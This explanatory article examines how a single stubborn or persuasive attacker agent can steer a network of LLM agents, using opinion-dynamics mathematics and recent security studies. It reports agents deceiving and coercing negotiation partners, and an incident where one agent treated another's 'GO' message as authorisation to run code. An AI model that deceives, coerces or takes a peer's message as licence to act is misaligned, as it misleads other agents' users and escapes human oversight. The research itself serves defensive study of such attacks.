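# How One Persuasive or Stubborn Agent Can Sway a Network of AI Agents

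## Open agent populations and influence between agents

An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and pursues a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one. Agents book travel, buy goods and review code. Increasingly, the other parties to these tasks are also agents, with different owners, and they have to reach agreement by exchanging messages. Sociologists have long studied how opinions spread through a group, using mathematical models that go back half a century, and for groups of AI agents this has also become a security question.

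Suppose six friends want to watch a meteor shower, and each sends a personal assistant to agree on a place. Five of the assistants have checked maps of light pollution and lean towards a remote valley. The sixth insists on a hotel in the middle of a city, perhaps because the assistant's owner earns a commission there, or because it has made a mistake and will not drop it. It answers every objection and never changes its position. The other five have instructions to weigh what their peers write, so after a few rounds these messages may well lead the group to book the city hotel, without anyone hacking the five assistants.

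Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested a two-agent version of this, in which two assistants negotiate a meeting slot for their users. When one assistant was told to persuade the other, it got its favourite slot in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%, but about as many runs then ended with no meeting.

### Many owners and no common instructions

An open environment is one that agents with different owners can enter and in which no single authority instructs them all. Agents are non-cooperative when they pursue their own goals, which may conflict with other agents' goals. The term comes from game theory and doesn't imply malice. For example, an assistant is non-cooperative if it insists on a Thursday meeting because its user has a dentist's appointment on Friday.

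The owner of a team of agents, unlike anyone in an open population, can instruct every agent. For example, a software company that runs a planner, a coder and a reviewer writes all three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation starts). It can give the agents one goal, order them to disregard an agent that misbehaves, and switch that agent off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for whoever an agent acts for. Agents with a single principal can have identical objectives, which rarely happens among people. With several principals, no common instruction reaches every agent, so the agents can reach agreement only through the messages they exchange.

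### Who can write to whom

In a network of AI agents, the agents are the nodes, the channels between them are the links, and the pattern of links is the topology. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents the topology as a function C(i, j, t), which equals 1 if agent i may send a message to agent j at time t and 0 if it may not. Links can therefore be one-way, and the topology can change while the agents talk. The framework also gives each agent its own utility function, separate from the system's overall objective. In a non-cooperative population, these functions differ between agents.

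Links also have weights. The attention weight w is the share of an agent's peer influence that comes from one peer, so the weights an agent gives its peers add up to 1. An agent that treats its five peers alike gives each a weight of 0.2. If one peer writes far more convincingly than the rest, that peer might get 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each.

Four topologies come up again and again:

- **Star.** One agent, the hub, has a link to everybody, and every other agent is a leaf with a link to the hub alone. Six agents need five links. A leaf gives the hub a weight of 1, for want of anyone else to listen to.
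- **Complete network.** Everybody can write to everybody, which for six agents means fifteen links.
- **Random network.** Each pair of agents has the same chance of a link. In a large network of this kind most agents end up with a number of links not far from the average, and nobody stands out much.
- **Network with a few large hubs.** Most agents have a handful of links and a few have a great many. Such networks can grow by preferential attachment, in which newcomers connect to whoever already has many connections.

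In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a security study of a single attacker among language-model agents, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) test only star and complete networks of four, six and eight agents. They chose these as extremes, since a star routes everything through a central agent and a complete network has no centre. The star is also common in practice because many commercial agent systems have an orchestrator that hands out tasks and collects the answers. But an open population probably looks more like a network with a few large hubs, and a six-agent star represents little of that structure beyond the hub itself. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) comes closer to real social structure by using ego networks, each made up of one person's contacts and the links among them.

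Hammond and colleagues point to a less visible kind of hub, the underlying model. Developers build most agents on a small number of models, so each model in effect connects an enormous number of agents. The model sends no messages between them, but it makes them alike, so an argument that persuades one agent will probably persuade others built on the same model.

### What counts as a belief

In this field, a belief is a list of probabilities, one for each option, that add up to 1. An agent choosing among five answers might hold 0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. This definition leaves open whether a language model believes things as a person does. It is useful because it records shifts too small to change an agent's stated choice. If an agent's probability for the right answer falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent is much closer to being wrong but may still give the same answer.

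Abedini and colleagues get these numbers by prompting the model in every round to write down its reasons, its answer, a probability for each option and a note for its own memory. In round zero, each agent does this before receiving any messages, which provides a baseline for measuring its peers' later influence. The weakness of this method is that the beliefs are self-reported, so the figures may not match whatever inside the model produces its next answer.

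Researchers measure persuasion in different ways. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published methods for scoring it. Some ask the listener for its stance before and after, some record what the listener does, such as whether it hands over money, and others have a second model grade the persuasive text with no listener involved. Smith and colleagues mostly measure behaviour, such as whether a reviewing agent approves a request. An agent can approve a request without any change in the belief it would report, so the results of these experiments are hard to compare directly.

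### An attacker that can only talk

The threat model in Abedini and colleagues' study, which defines what an attacker can and cannot do, assumes an attacker who is weak by the usual standards of computer security. The attacker controls an agent in the network. That agent can message only the peers it is linked to, in the prescribed format and when its turn comes. The attacker knows how the protocol works and roughly what the group is trying to do, but not the topology, the other agents' system prompts or their starting beliefs. The attacker cannot change the other agents' instructions or add or remove links, and its agent's language model reasons no better than theirs. The attack succeeds if the group settles on the outcome the attacker wanted, or if a majority adopts the attacker's opinion.

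In the experiments, all agents receive the same multiple-choice question. The attacker also receives a randomly chosen wrong answer, with instructions to defend it as its own view and explain to the others why they are mistaken. One sample question asks where you would find a jellyfish that nobody has captured. The attacker has to argue for "store", although the options include the Mediterranean and the Atlantic.

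The threat model describes a population of self-interested agents with private goals, but in the experiments the honest agents are prompted to work together on the question and to update when a peer's reasoning seems valid. Only the attacker has a different goal. These honest agents are probably easier to sway than agents that expect every other agent to pursue its own goals.

Prompt injection is a different attack. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows it as if its owner had written it. Hammond and colleagues describe a self-replicating form, in which each compromised agent forwards the malicious instruction to the next. The assistants in the meteor case, by contrast, still obey their owners conscientiously but choose the wrong hotel. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none in the messages,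 which contain only an answer and some reasons for it.

In practice, arguments and orders are harder to separate, because a language model receives both as text in the same context window. Abedini and colleagues' most persuasive setting tells the agent to write in imperatives ("must", "have to"). A short message can be enough to sway an agent. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which internal OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test turned a package manager into a shared message board. One agent had reasoned that it should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this for authorisation and ran the code. All of these agents belonged to one company, so having a single owner does not guarantee that agents will not sway each other in this way.

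### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith and colleagues distinguish three ways one agent can steer another, based on what each does to the target's decision. In the scheduling case, an assistant that wants Thursday can point out that Thursday would leave both users a clear Friday. This is persuasion, in which information, arguments or framing lead the target to prefer the requested action. The assistant can also deceive the target by inventing a flight that its user has to catch. This puts a false premise into the target's reasoning, and to do it well the assistant must know what the target cannot check and keep its story consistent. Or the assistant can coerce the target by threatening to file a bad report about it, as happened in some of their runs. Coercion of this kind penalizes refusal without misrepresenting the facts.

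Dementaviciute and colleagues define persuasion more broadly. They include both rational persuasion, which works openly through arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly and includes deception. A model that is "persuasive" in their sense may just be good at deceiving. The narrower definitions are more useful for thinking about defences, because fact-checking can catch an invented flight but doesn't help against a sound argument for a bad cause.

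These forms of influence are hard to separate in an experiment. Smith and colleagues forbade fabrication in their persuasion condition, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts in their three oversight environments still contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. In the coercion condition, the figure was 42%. By Smith and colleagues' definitions, the attacker in Abedini and colleagues' experiments is also largely a deceiver, because it argues for a deliberately wrong answer and conceals that someone assigned it that answer.

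Coercion is also hard to represent in any model built on beliefs. An assistant can remain 90% confident that Tuesday is the better day and still accept Thursday to avoid the bad report. Models of opinion change can represent messages that alter an agent's beliefs, but a threat that works without altering them requires a model of incentives.

### Refusing to move and moving others

Stubbornness and persuasiveness are different properties, though people often conflate them when describing a forceful participant in a meeting. Stubbornness is how little an agent's own position moves, while persuasiveness is how far other agents move when they hear it. A strictly stubborn agent never changes its position, whatever it hears. In a network model, stubbornness is part of the agent's own update rule, the function that turns its present belief and incoming messages into its next belief. Persuasiveness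 appears in the attention weights that other agents give it, so it depends on the listeners as much as on the speaker.

Abedini and colleagues control stubbornness and persuasiveness with separate blocks of instructions. One block sets agreeableness, the opposite of stubbornness. At the high setting, an agent should shift its belief by 70 to 80% towards a peer that offers almost any reasoning. At the low setting, it should keep its belief unchanged in most rounds and move by 2 to 5% only when a peer has shown the agent's answer to be impossible. The other block sets persuasion. At the high setting, the agent should try to win over at least 60% of its peers, never hedge, and escalate when they resist. At the low setting, it should offer a tentative view and accept disagreement. An experimenter can combine the settings freely, for example to create an agent that argues tentatively but rarely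 changes its belief.

Abedini and colleagues give two different versions of their main claim. Their abstract attributes the takeover of a network to an agent that is stubborn *and* persuasive, while their conclusion attributes it to one that is stubborn *or* persuasive. Their mathematics supports a version in which stubbornness alone is enough, provided that the other agents are fully agreeable.

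Comparisons between models also suggest that persuasiveness and stubbornness are separate traits. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports shifts in belief as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. Mistral-Nemo was among the best persuaders, with an average shift of about 0.15, and also among the easiest to persuade. DeepSeek-R1 was only an average persuader, but its own beliefs barely shifted (about 0.04). In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested eight models on moral dilemmas, susceptibility varied far more between models than the ability to persuade. These models are old, and their rankings are of no use today. Still, the best persuaders in the 2025 comparison were close to being the easiest to persuade, when they should have been the hardest if persuasiveness and stubbornness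 were one trait.

Persuasiveness may not be a single trait. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine methods on the same fifteen models, seven of the models came first on at least one method. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable methods was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of the disagreement came from models that refused the manipulative tasks, so a low score can reflect refusal rather than a lack of persuasive ability.

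Stubbornness is easy to mistake for good judgement. Robinson and colleagues study vigilance, the ability to take good advice and reject bad advice, in agents that navigate websites, shop online and choose code changes while an adviser sends them suggestions. Bad advice cut the agents' success sharply, and helpful advice raised it by about 20 percentage points on average. A stubborn agent that ignored all advice would have avoided the loss but missed the gain. Being good at the task gave little protection, as success without an adviser correlated only weakly with success under malicious advice (r = 0.28, not statistically significant). However, the correlation is based on only 18 pairs of model and environment, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

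### Why tests of single agents miss this

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three modes. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, such as sellers who should be competing. Seven risk factors apply across these modes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

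A stubborn agent that sways a network falls mainly under network effects and multi-agent security. The failure mode depends on why the agent holds its position. If the sixth assistant is promoting the city hotel to earn its owner a commission, the failure is conflict. If it has merely misread the map, the failure is miscoordination, though its messages could be the same in both cases.

Under each of these factors, a system that works as intended on its own can still do harm when it interacts with other systems. Hammond and colleagues give a small demonstration with two driving models, one trained to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Each model works well in the country whose rule it learned, but together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in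 2 of 40. Huang and colleagues report similar failures in group decisions, where agents dropped a plan that met the required standards once a designated authority favoured another.

In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, security testing of the leading models covered only individual systems. Researchers have since begun to test how agents interact, but often with only two at a time. Smith and colleagues gathered more than 52,000 usable transcripts, all between pairs of agents, from four of their five environments. They note that their results do not address cascades. A cascade, in which influence passes from one agent to the next, requires at least three agents.

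## How one agent that never changes its mind moves the rest

The statistician Morris DeGroot published one of the best-known models of opinion in a network in 1974. Its agents only average the opinions they hear, without considering the reasons behind them or who is speaking. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows when a group of such agents ends up near the truth. The same averaging explains how one agent that never changes its opinion can bring the whole group to its position.

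### Averaging and consensus

Let an agent's belief be one number between 0 and 1, such as the probability an assistant puts on the city hotel being the right choice. (With more than two options, the agent treats each option's probability in the same way.) In every round the agent keeps a share α of its current belief, which is its peer resistance. It takes the rest from its peers, in proportion to the attention weights it gives them:

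bᵢ(t+1) = αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the attention weight that agent i gives to agent j. If an assistant has α = 0.5 and a belief of 0.2, and its peers average 0.6, its belief moves to 0.4. The values of α and w stay fixed throughout the conversation.

If every agent listens to every other, either directly or through other agents, they nearly always end up agreeing. As long as they disagree, some agent at each extreme listens to an agent with a less extreme belief, so the range of beliefs keeps shrinking. The exceptions are networks in which beliefs cycle. For example, two agents that each drop their own belief and copy the other's will swap beliefs forever. Such cycles are impossible if even one agent keeps part of its own belief.

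The belief the agents end up sharing is the average of their starting beliefs, weighted by each agent's influence s. The influences add up to 1, and each agent's influence equals the sum of its listeners' influences (counting itself as a listener), each multiplied by the share of that listener's new belief that comes from the agent. With these weights, the average s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + …, where b is an agent's current belief, stays the same in every round. Once all the agents hold the same belief, the average equals that belief, so the shared belief must equal the average they started with.

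Golub and Jackson give an example with three agents. Agent 1 splits its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. Their influences are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, respectively. Agent 3 has the least influence because only agent 1 listens to it, with half its attention. If agent 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, all three end at 0.4.

When all links run both ways and all agents have the same peer resistance and split their attention equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of links. In a complete network of six agents, each has an influence of 1/6. In a star of six, each leaf has 1/10 and the hub has 1/2, and the hub's influence stays at 1/2 however many leaves are added.

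### When the crowd is wise

Golub and Jackson suppose that each agent's starting belief is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. They call a growing network wise if everyone's final belief gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of agents increases. For this to happen, the largest individual influence must shrink to zero, because the errors don't cancel in an average if any one of them keeps a fixed weight.

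A complete network of N agents meets this condition because each agent's influence is 1/N. A star network does not, because half of the hub's error stays in the consensus however large the network grows. A network with a few large hubs meets the condition if the biggest hub's share of all links shrinks toward zero as the network grows. If attention can be unequal or one-sided, a small fixed group can also distort the consensus by receiving a steady share of everyone's attention, even if only through intermediaries.

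The condition also assumes that everybody starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, a 2016 draft, drops this assumption and finds that networks that pass Golub and Jackson's test may then fail. It divides the network into territories, one around each informed agent, and each informed agent's starting belief counts roughly in proportion to the links in its territory. The outcome may therefore reflect only a fraction of what the group knew. An agent with a firm opinion would gain influence by speaking first among agents that have none.

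### Adding one stubborn agent

Peer resistance increases an agent's influence, because an agent that changes its belief slowly keeps sending out something close to its starting belief while the others move towards it. In a complete network with equal attention, influence is proportional to 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of its own belief an agent keeps in each round. Suppose five of the stargazing assistants keep half. If the sixth also keeps half, its influence is 1/6. If it keeps 90%, its influence is 1/2, equal to the other five combined. Its influence is 0.91 at 99% and 0.99 at 99.9%, and a stubborn agent, with α = 1, has all the influence.

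This also holds in other networks, and the proof uses only the gap between each ordinary agent's belief and the stubborn agent's. The stubborn agent's gap is always zero. Each ordinary agent's new gap is at most the weighted average of the old gaps of the agents it listens to, including itself.

1. Call the largest gap at the start G. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no gap ever grows beyond G.
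2. Some agent listens directly to the stubborn agent and takes a share ε of its new belief from it. That share brings in a gap of zero, so after one round this listener's gap is at most (1 − ε)G.
3. Anyone who listens to this listener now averages in a gap smaller than G, so its own gap drops below G a round later. The reduction travels along the chains of attention in this way. Agents that keep part of their own belief never lose it completely, so after some number of rounds every gap is at most cG, where c is less than 1.
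4. The value of c depends only on the weights, which do not change. The same number of rounds again brings every gap to at most c²G, then c³G, and so on towards zero.

The size of ε affects only how long this takes. An agent that gives the stubborn agent a thousandth of its attention ends up with the same opinion as one that gives it half.

Earlier proofs assumed that every ordinary agent trusts the stubborn one directly. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, showed that a single listener is enough if chains of attention link all the ordinary agents to one another. An owner who tells an assistant to ignore the attacker therefore gains little while the assistant still listens to others who don't. An agent is out of reach only if no chain of attention leads from it to the attacker. (Agents anchored to their starting beliefs hold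 out in part, but they do more than average.)

Agents often announce a choice without the probability behind it. Abrahamsson and colleagues model this case with agents that pick action 1 with probability equal to their current belief, and action 0 otherwise, while their peers average the actions. The group still herds to the stubborn agent's position, meaning the chance of finding any agent noticeably far from it goes to zero. Their longer paper, *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics* (2020), proves that the group also herds when a drifting agent replaces the stubborn one.

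The group ends up at the stubborn agent's view whether that view is right or wrong. If it is wrong, adding more agents does not help in the long run. Golub and Jackson's condition requires every agent's influence to shrink toward zero as the group grows, but the stubborn agent's influence stays at 1, the maximum, at any group size.

Averaging agents are easy to sway because they count repetition as evidence. Golub and Jackson point out that a weighted average is a rational response to the first round of messages if the errors follow a normal distribution and the weights match each peer's precision. But the agents keep using the same weights in later rounds, as if every message contained new information. A stubborn agent may have only one piece of evidence, or none, but its listeners count its opinion again in every round. A careful reasoner would not count the same evidence twice. Acemoglu,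 Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009) also note in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* that a Bayesian listener, which updates by the rules of probability, would hardly change its opinion if it thought the sender was probably trying to mislead it.

Golub and Jackson also contrast averaging with settings in which agents see the results of each other's actions. In those settings, a stubborn agent can help by persisting with an action that others have neglected. Its neighbours see how well the action works and adopt it if it beats their own. The stargazing assistants have no such check, because nobody sees the sky over the city until the booking is made and the friends have arrived.

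### How long the takeover takes

Even when an attacker is certain to win over the honest agents, it can still take too long to matter. Suppose the network is complete, so every agent hears every other, and the honest agents start at 0 while the attacker stays at 1. In each round, an honest agent gives its own belief a weight of α = 1/2 and splits the rest equally among the other agents, with a share w of that rest going to the attacker. The honest agents start with the same belief and hear the same things, so their beliefs stay identical. Only the attacker's belief, which has a total weight of (1 − α)w, pulls them toward 1, so the gap between them and the attacker is multiplied by 1 − (1 − α)w each round.

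With 5 agents, w is 1/4 and the factor is 0.875. The gap after t rounds is 0.875ᵗ, so it halves about every 5 rounds. With 101 agents, w is 1/100 and the gap is 0.995ᵗ, so it halves about every 138 rounds. The table shows the honest agents' belief in the attacker's answer.

| Rounds | 5 agents | 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.487 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.095 |
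| 138 | 1.000 | 0.499 |

If the discussion stops after ten rounds, the attacker has won over the group of 5 but barely moved the group of 101. Ten rounds is realistic, because Abedini and colleagues report that their networks usually settle in fewer. So the theorem alone is a weak reason to worry about a large group with equal attention.

If the attacker in the group of 101 writes so persuasively that each honest agent gives it a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.01, the factor drops to 0.9 and the gap halves in about seven rounds. Among agents that only average, a stubborn agent eventually pulls the group to its own position, and being persuasive lets it do so sooner. An agent that is only stubborn needs a long discussion or a small group, but one that is also persuasive can sway a large group in a short discussion.

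The topology also affects the speed. A stubborn hub in a star is the only agent its leaves hear, so with α = 0.5 the gap halves every round, however many leaves there are. A stubborn leaf has to move the other leaves through the hub, which they meanwhile pull back towards their old position. With equal attention, the gap takes about 10 rounds to halve in a star of 5 agents and about 276 in a star of 101, roughly twice as long as in a complete network of the same size.

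### Several stubborn agents

If stubborn agents disagree with one another, the ordinary agents cannot join them all. They settle somewhere in between, and the place follows from one observation. Once nobody moves any more, each ordinary agent's belief must equal the attention-weighted average of its peers' beliefs. Write bₐ for the list of the ordinary agents' final beliefs and bₛ for the stubborn agents' positions. The matrix Wₐ contains the attention weights that ordinary agents give one another, and Wₛ the weights they give the stubborn agents. Then bₐ = Wₐbₐ + Wₛbₛ, and solving for bₐ gives

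bₐ = (I − Wₐ)⁻¹ Wₛ bₛ

where I is the identity matrix. Abedini and colleagues take this formula from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. The ordinary agents' starting beliefs do not appear in it, so whatever they knew at the outset is lost. Their peer resistance does not appear either. An ordinary agent that keeps 95% of its belief in each round holds out longer than one that keeps half, but ends in the same place.

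The formula is easier to picture as a random walk that starts at an ordinary agent and moves from peer to peer until it reaches a stubborn agent. At each step, the probability of moving to a peer is the attention weight the current agent gives that peer. The starting agent's final belief is the average of the stubborn agents' positions, weighted by the chance that the walk stops at each. This works because the inverse matrix is the sum I + Wₐ + Wₐ² + …, whose terms cover walks that reach a stubborn agent directly, through one intermediary, through two, and so on. If a finite network has only one stubborn agent and everyone can reach it, the walk is certain to stop there eventually, so everyone ends at that agent's position.

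Suppose four assistants stand in a line, and the two at the ends are stubborn. One supports the valley (position 0) and the other supports the hotel (position 1). A random walk from the assistant next to the valley's supporter stops at the hotel end one time in three, so that assistant settles at 1/3 and the other ordinary assistant settles at 2/3. In a complete network with equal attention, only the number of stubborn agents on each side matters. Two for the hotel and one for the valley bring everybody else to 2/3, however many ordinary agents there are.

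In these examples, the ordinary agents' beliefs settle, even though they still disagree with the stubborn agents. That depends on all the agents updating at the same time. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) instead models agents that meet in pairs at random times, and each ordinary agent moves its belief part of the way towards that of the agent it has just met. If the stubborn agents hold different opinions, the ordinary agents' beliefs never stop fluctuating. The random walk still gives their long-run averages, but an agent's belief at any moment depends on which side it heard from last. A group that votes at a fixed deadline could therefore reach different decisions on different days, even if nothing else changed.

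Acemoglu, Como and colleagues also find that, in many large networks, most ordinary agents have nearly the same average belief regardless of their position. This happens when few links lead to stubborn agents and a random walk's location soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point, because the walk has then usually moved all over the network before it stops. They show that large random networks, small-world networks and networks with a few large hubs can all meet these conditions.

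Hunter and Zaman (2022) use the same equilibrium to work out where stubborn agents would shift a population's opinions the most. They find that the equilibrium still holds when interactions are random and ordinary users grow more stubborn over time.

A few stubborn agents can block a consensus. In the voter model, where an agent copies one randomly chosen neighbour, researchers call a stubborn agent a zealot. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) puts equal numbers of zealots on two sides and finds that the fraction needed to keep the sides nearly balanced falls as the population grows. With 1,000 voters, five zealots on each side are enough to keep the others changing their minds indefinitely.

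### Populations too large for one zealot

In an infinite network, a random walk may never reach the stubborn agent. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, placed one zealot on an infinite grid of voters who copy their nearest neighbours. This zealot is weaker than a stubborn agent because, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), its neighbours can flip it, though it returns to its favoured opinion on its own at a certain rate.

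Mobilia measured opinion on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity with the zealot, and started every voter at 0. On a line, the zealot eventually wins over every voter, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/√t, where t is time. On a flat grid it also wins, but the gap shrinks extremely slowly, as 1/ln t. In three dimensions it does not win, and opinion settles at a level that is inversely proportional to the distance from the zealot and low even close by. In one case Mobilia calculated, a voter about three steps away settles at 0.034, which means a 51.7% chance of siding with the zealot.

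The difference comes from a known property of random walks. On a line or a flat grid, a random walk eventually visits every point, so every voter's opinion traces back to the zealot. In three dimensions, a walk has more room to wander and may never reach the zealot.

Every population of AI agents is finite, and on a finite grid of any dimension the zealot eventually converts every voter, because full agreement with the zealot is the only state that cannot change. The number of dimensions affects how long this takes. Mobilia estimates that the time to sway a sizeable part of the population grows with the square of the number of voters on a line, slightly faster than the number of voters on a flat grid, and in proportion to the number of voters in three dimensions. A long chain of agents that each listen only to their neighbours is therefore the slowest of the three to sway, even though a zealot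 would eventually convert all of an infinite chain.

### Forceful agents that sometimes listen

The takeover also depends on the attacker never changing its belief. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi replace the stubborn agent with a forceful one, which usually influences the agents it meets without changing its own belief but is occasionally influenced by them. They call this the assumption that "no man is an island". When two agents meet, either both adopt the average of their beliefs, or the forceful agent moves the other towards its own belief without changing it, or neither agent's belief changes.

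Under this assumption, the whole population reaches a consensus even if several forceful agents start with very different beliefs. The consensus value depends on the random order of the meetings, but its expected value is again a weighted average of the starting beliefs. Without forceful agents, every weight would be 1/N, so the amount by which an agent's weight exceeds 1/N measures the influence it gains from the imbalance.

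Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi prove upper bounds on this excess. The bounds rise with the amount of one-sided influence in the population and fall as information mixes faster through the network. In a well-mixed network, a forceful agent hears from agents who have heard from everyone else, so the group moderates the forceful agent's views before they spread far. If the network consists of loosely linked clusters, the forceful agent mostly hears its own opinion repeated by agents it has already persuaded. Acemoglu and his coauthors conclude that the excess disappears as a network grows, provided that the network stays well mixed, the number of forceful agents stays fixed, and each influences only a fixed number of others.

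Their example with six agents shows the effect of clusters. The agents form two groups of three, joined by a single link, and one agent is forceful towards one other in half of their meetings. If both belong to the same group, the forceful agent's weight is 0.197, compared with an even share of 0.167, and the weight of the agent it influences drops to 0.137. If they belong to different groups, each member of the forceful agent's group has a weight of 0.208 and each member of the other group has 0.125. The forceful agent's companions gain as much weight as it does, although they are not forceful, because their beliefs blend with its own before it passes them on.

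In a large network, an agent that listens even slightly to its peers has far less long-run influence than one that never changes its mind. In the complete network with equal attention, where the other agents keep half of their belief in each round, an agent that keeps 99% has a long-run influence of 0.91 in a network of six but less than 0.05 in a network of 1,001. A strictly stubborn agent has an influence of 1 in both. Over ten rounds, however, the agent that keeps 99% moves less than a tenth of the way towards its peers, so in a short discussion they would find it hard to distinguish from one that never moves.

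## How position, attention and prior beliefs set the attacker's share

Given enough rounds with one stubborn agent, averaging agents end up at its position and keep no trace of their own starting beliefs. A language-model agent is unlikely to lose its starting beliefs so completely, because its instructions stay in its context window. The assistant that favours the remote valley rereads its owner's wishes in every round, however many messages about the city hotel it has received.

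In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) added this kind of memory to the averaging model by assuming that whatever formed a person's first opinion keeps acting on it in every later period. They wanted a single process that could produce both conformity and lasting disagreement, which sociologists had explained with rival theories. In this model, a stubborn agent rarely brings the others all the way to its opinion. How far it moves them depends on its position in the network, how much attention it gets and how firmly the others hold on to their starting beliefs.

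### A pull back to the starting belief

Abedini and colleagues use a version of the model in which every agent has its own settings. If sᵢ is the belief agent i starts with, its next belief is

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

The first term pulls the agent back toward its starting belief. Anchoring, γ, is the share of the new belief that comes from the starting belief, and it stays the same in every round. The agent splits the remainder between its current belief and its peers' beliefs as an averaging agent would, with α as its peer resistance. The equation reduces to the averaging model when γ = 0, and an agent with γ = 1 never changes its belief.

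Anchoring and peer resistance both slow changes in an agent's belief. Peer resistance gives weight to the agent's current belief, which shifts as its peers persuade it, while anchoring gives permanent weight to its initial belief. Suppose an assistant started at 0.2 for the hotel, has drifted to 0.5, and hears an average of 0.8 from its peers. With α = 0.5 and no anchoring, it moves to 0.65. With γ = 0.25 as well, a quarter of the weight in its new belief goes to the initial 0.2, and it moves only to 0.54.

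### Susceptibility

Once beliefs have settled, an agent's next belief equals its current one. The equation then reduces to a split between the agent's starting belief and the average of its peers:

bᵢ = (1 − ψᵢ) sᵢ + ψᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ, with ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)]

Susceptibility, ψ, is the weight an agent's update gives to its peers, divided by the combined weight it gives to its peers and its starting belief. An agent with γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5 takes 0.375 of each new belief from its peers and 0.25 from its starting belief, so its ψ is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. Friedkin and Johnsen derived the same quantity for a group of two in which one person's belief never changes. The other person closes a fixed proportion of the gap between them, which is ψ in the symbols used here.

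Without anchoring, ψ is 1 at any level of peer resistance below 1, so peer resistance only delays the takeover of unanchored agents. Peer resistance has a lasting effect when combined with a little anchoring. At γ = 0.05, ψ is 0.95 for an agent that keeps none of its current belief and 0.66 for one that keeps 90% of it. The starting belief supplies 5% of every update in both cases, but the peers' contribution drops from 95% to 9.5%.

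### The attacker's share in any network

Let s be the list of starting beliefs, W the matrix of attention weights, and Ψ a diagonal matrix of the agents' susceptibilities. Solving the settled equation for all agents at once gives

b = V s, where V = (I − ΨW)⁻¹ (I − Ψ)

Friedkin and Johnsen interpret the entry vᵢⱼ as the total influence, direct and indirect, of agent j on agent i's final opinion. Each row of V adds up to 1, so every final belief is a weighted average of starting beliefs. The attacker's share is the average of the entries in the attacker's column, r = (v₁ₐ + v₂ₐ + … + v_Nₐ)/N. If r is 0.36, raising the attacker's starting belief by 0.1 raises the group's average final belief by 0.036.

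*Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) proves that the settled beliefs exist and are unique if every agent is anchored or has a chain of attention leading to an agent that is anchored or stubborn. This holds for networks of any shape, including those with one-way links.

The random walk from the averaging model also applies here, with one change described in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024). At each agent, the walk stops with probability 1 − ψ and otherwise moves to a peer chosen by attention weight. The entry vᵢⱼ is the chance that a walk from agent i stops at agent j. A walk that reaches the attacker always stops there. If no other agent is anchored, the walk can't stop anywhere else, so the attacker's share is 100%. In an anchored group, the walk may stop at any agent it visits before reaching the attacker.

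Anchoring can also be pictured as adding stubborn agents to the network. In *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012), each partly stubborn agent in effect has a private neighbour that always repeats the agent's starting belief, so the attacker competes with one such neighbour for every anchored agent. For example, a complete network with equal attention might have one attacker and 100 honest agents, only one of them anchored, with ψ = 0.6. The 99 unanchored agents then settle on a mix of 72% the attacker's belief and 28% the anchored agent's starting belief. Their own starting beliefs have no effect. If ten honest agents are anchored, the attacker's share falls to 20%.

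### Hub, complete network and leaf

Abedini and colleagues give closed-form formulas for the attacker's share at three positions, assuming all honest agents have the same ψ. The formulas follow from the settled equation by tracking how much of each final belief comes from the attacker.

An attacker at the hub of a star network is each leaf's only peer, so each leaf ends up with weight ψ on the attacker's belief and 1 − ψ on its own starting belief.

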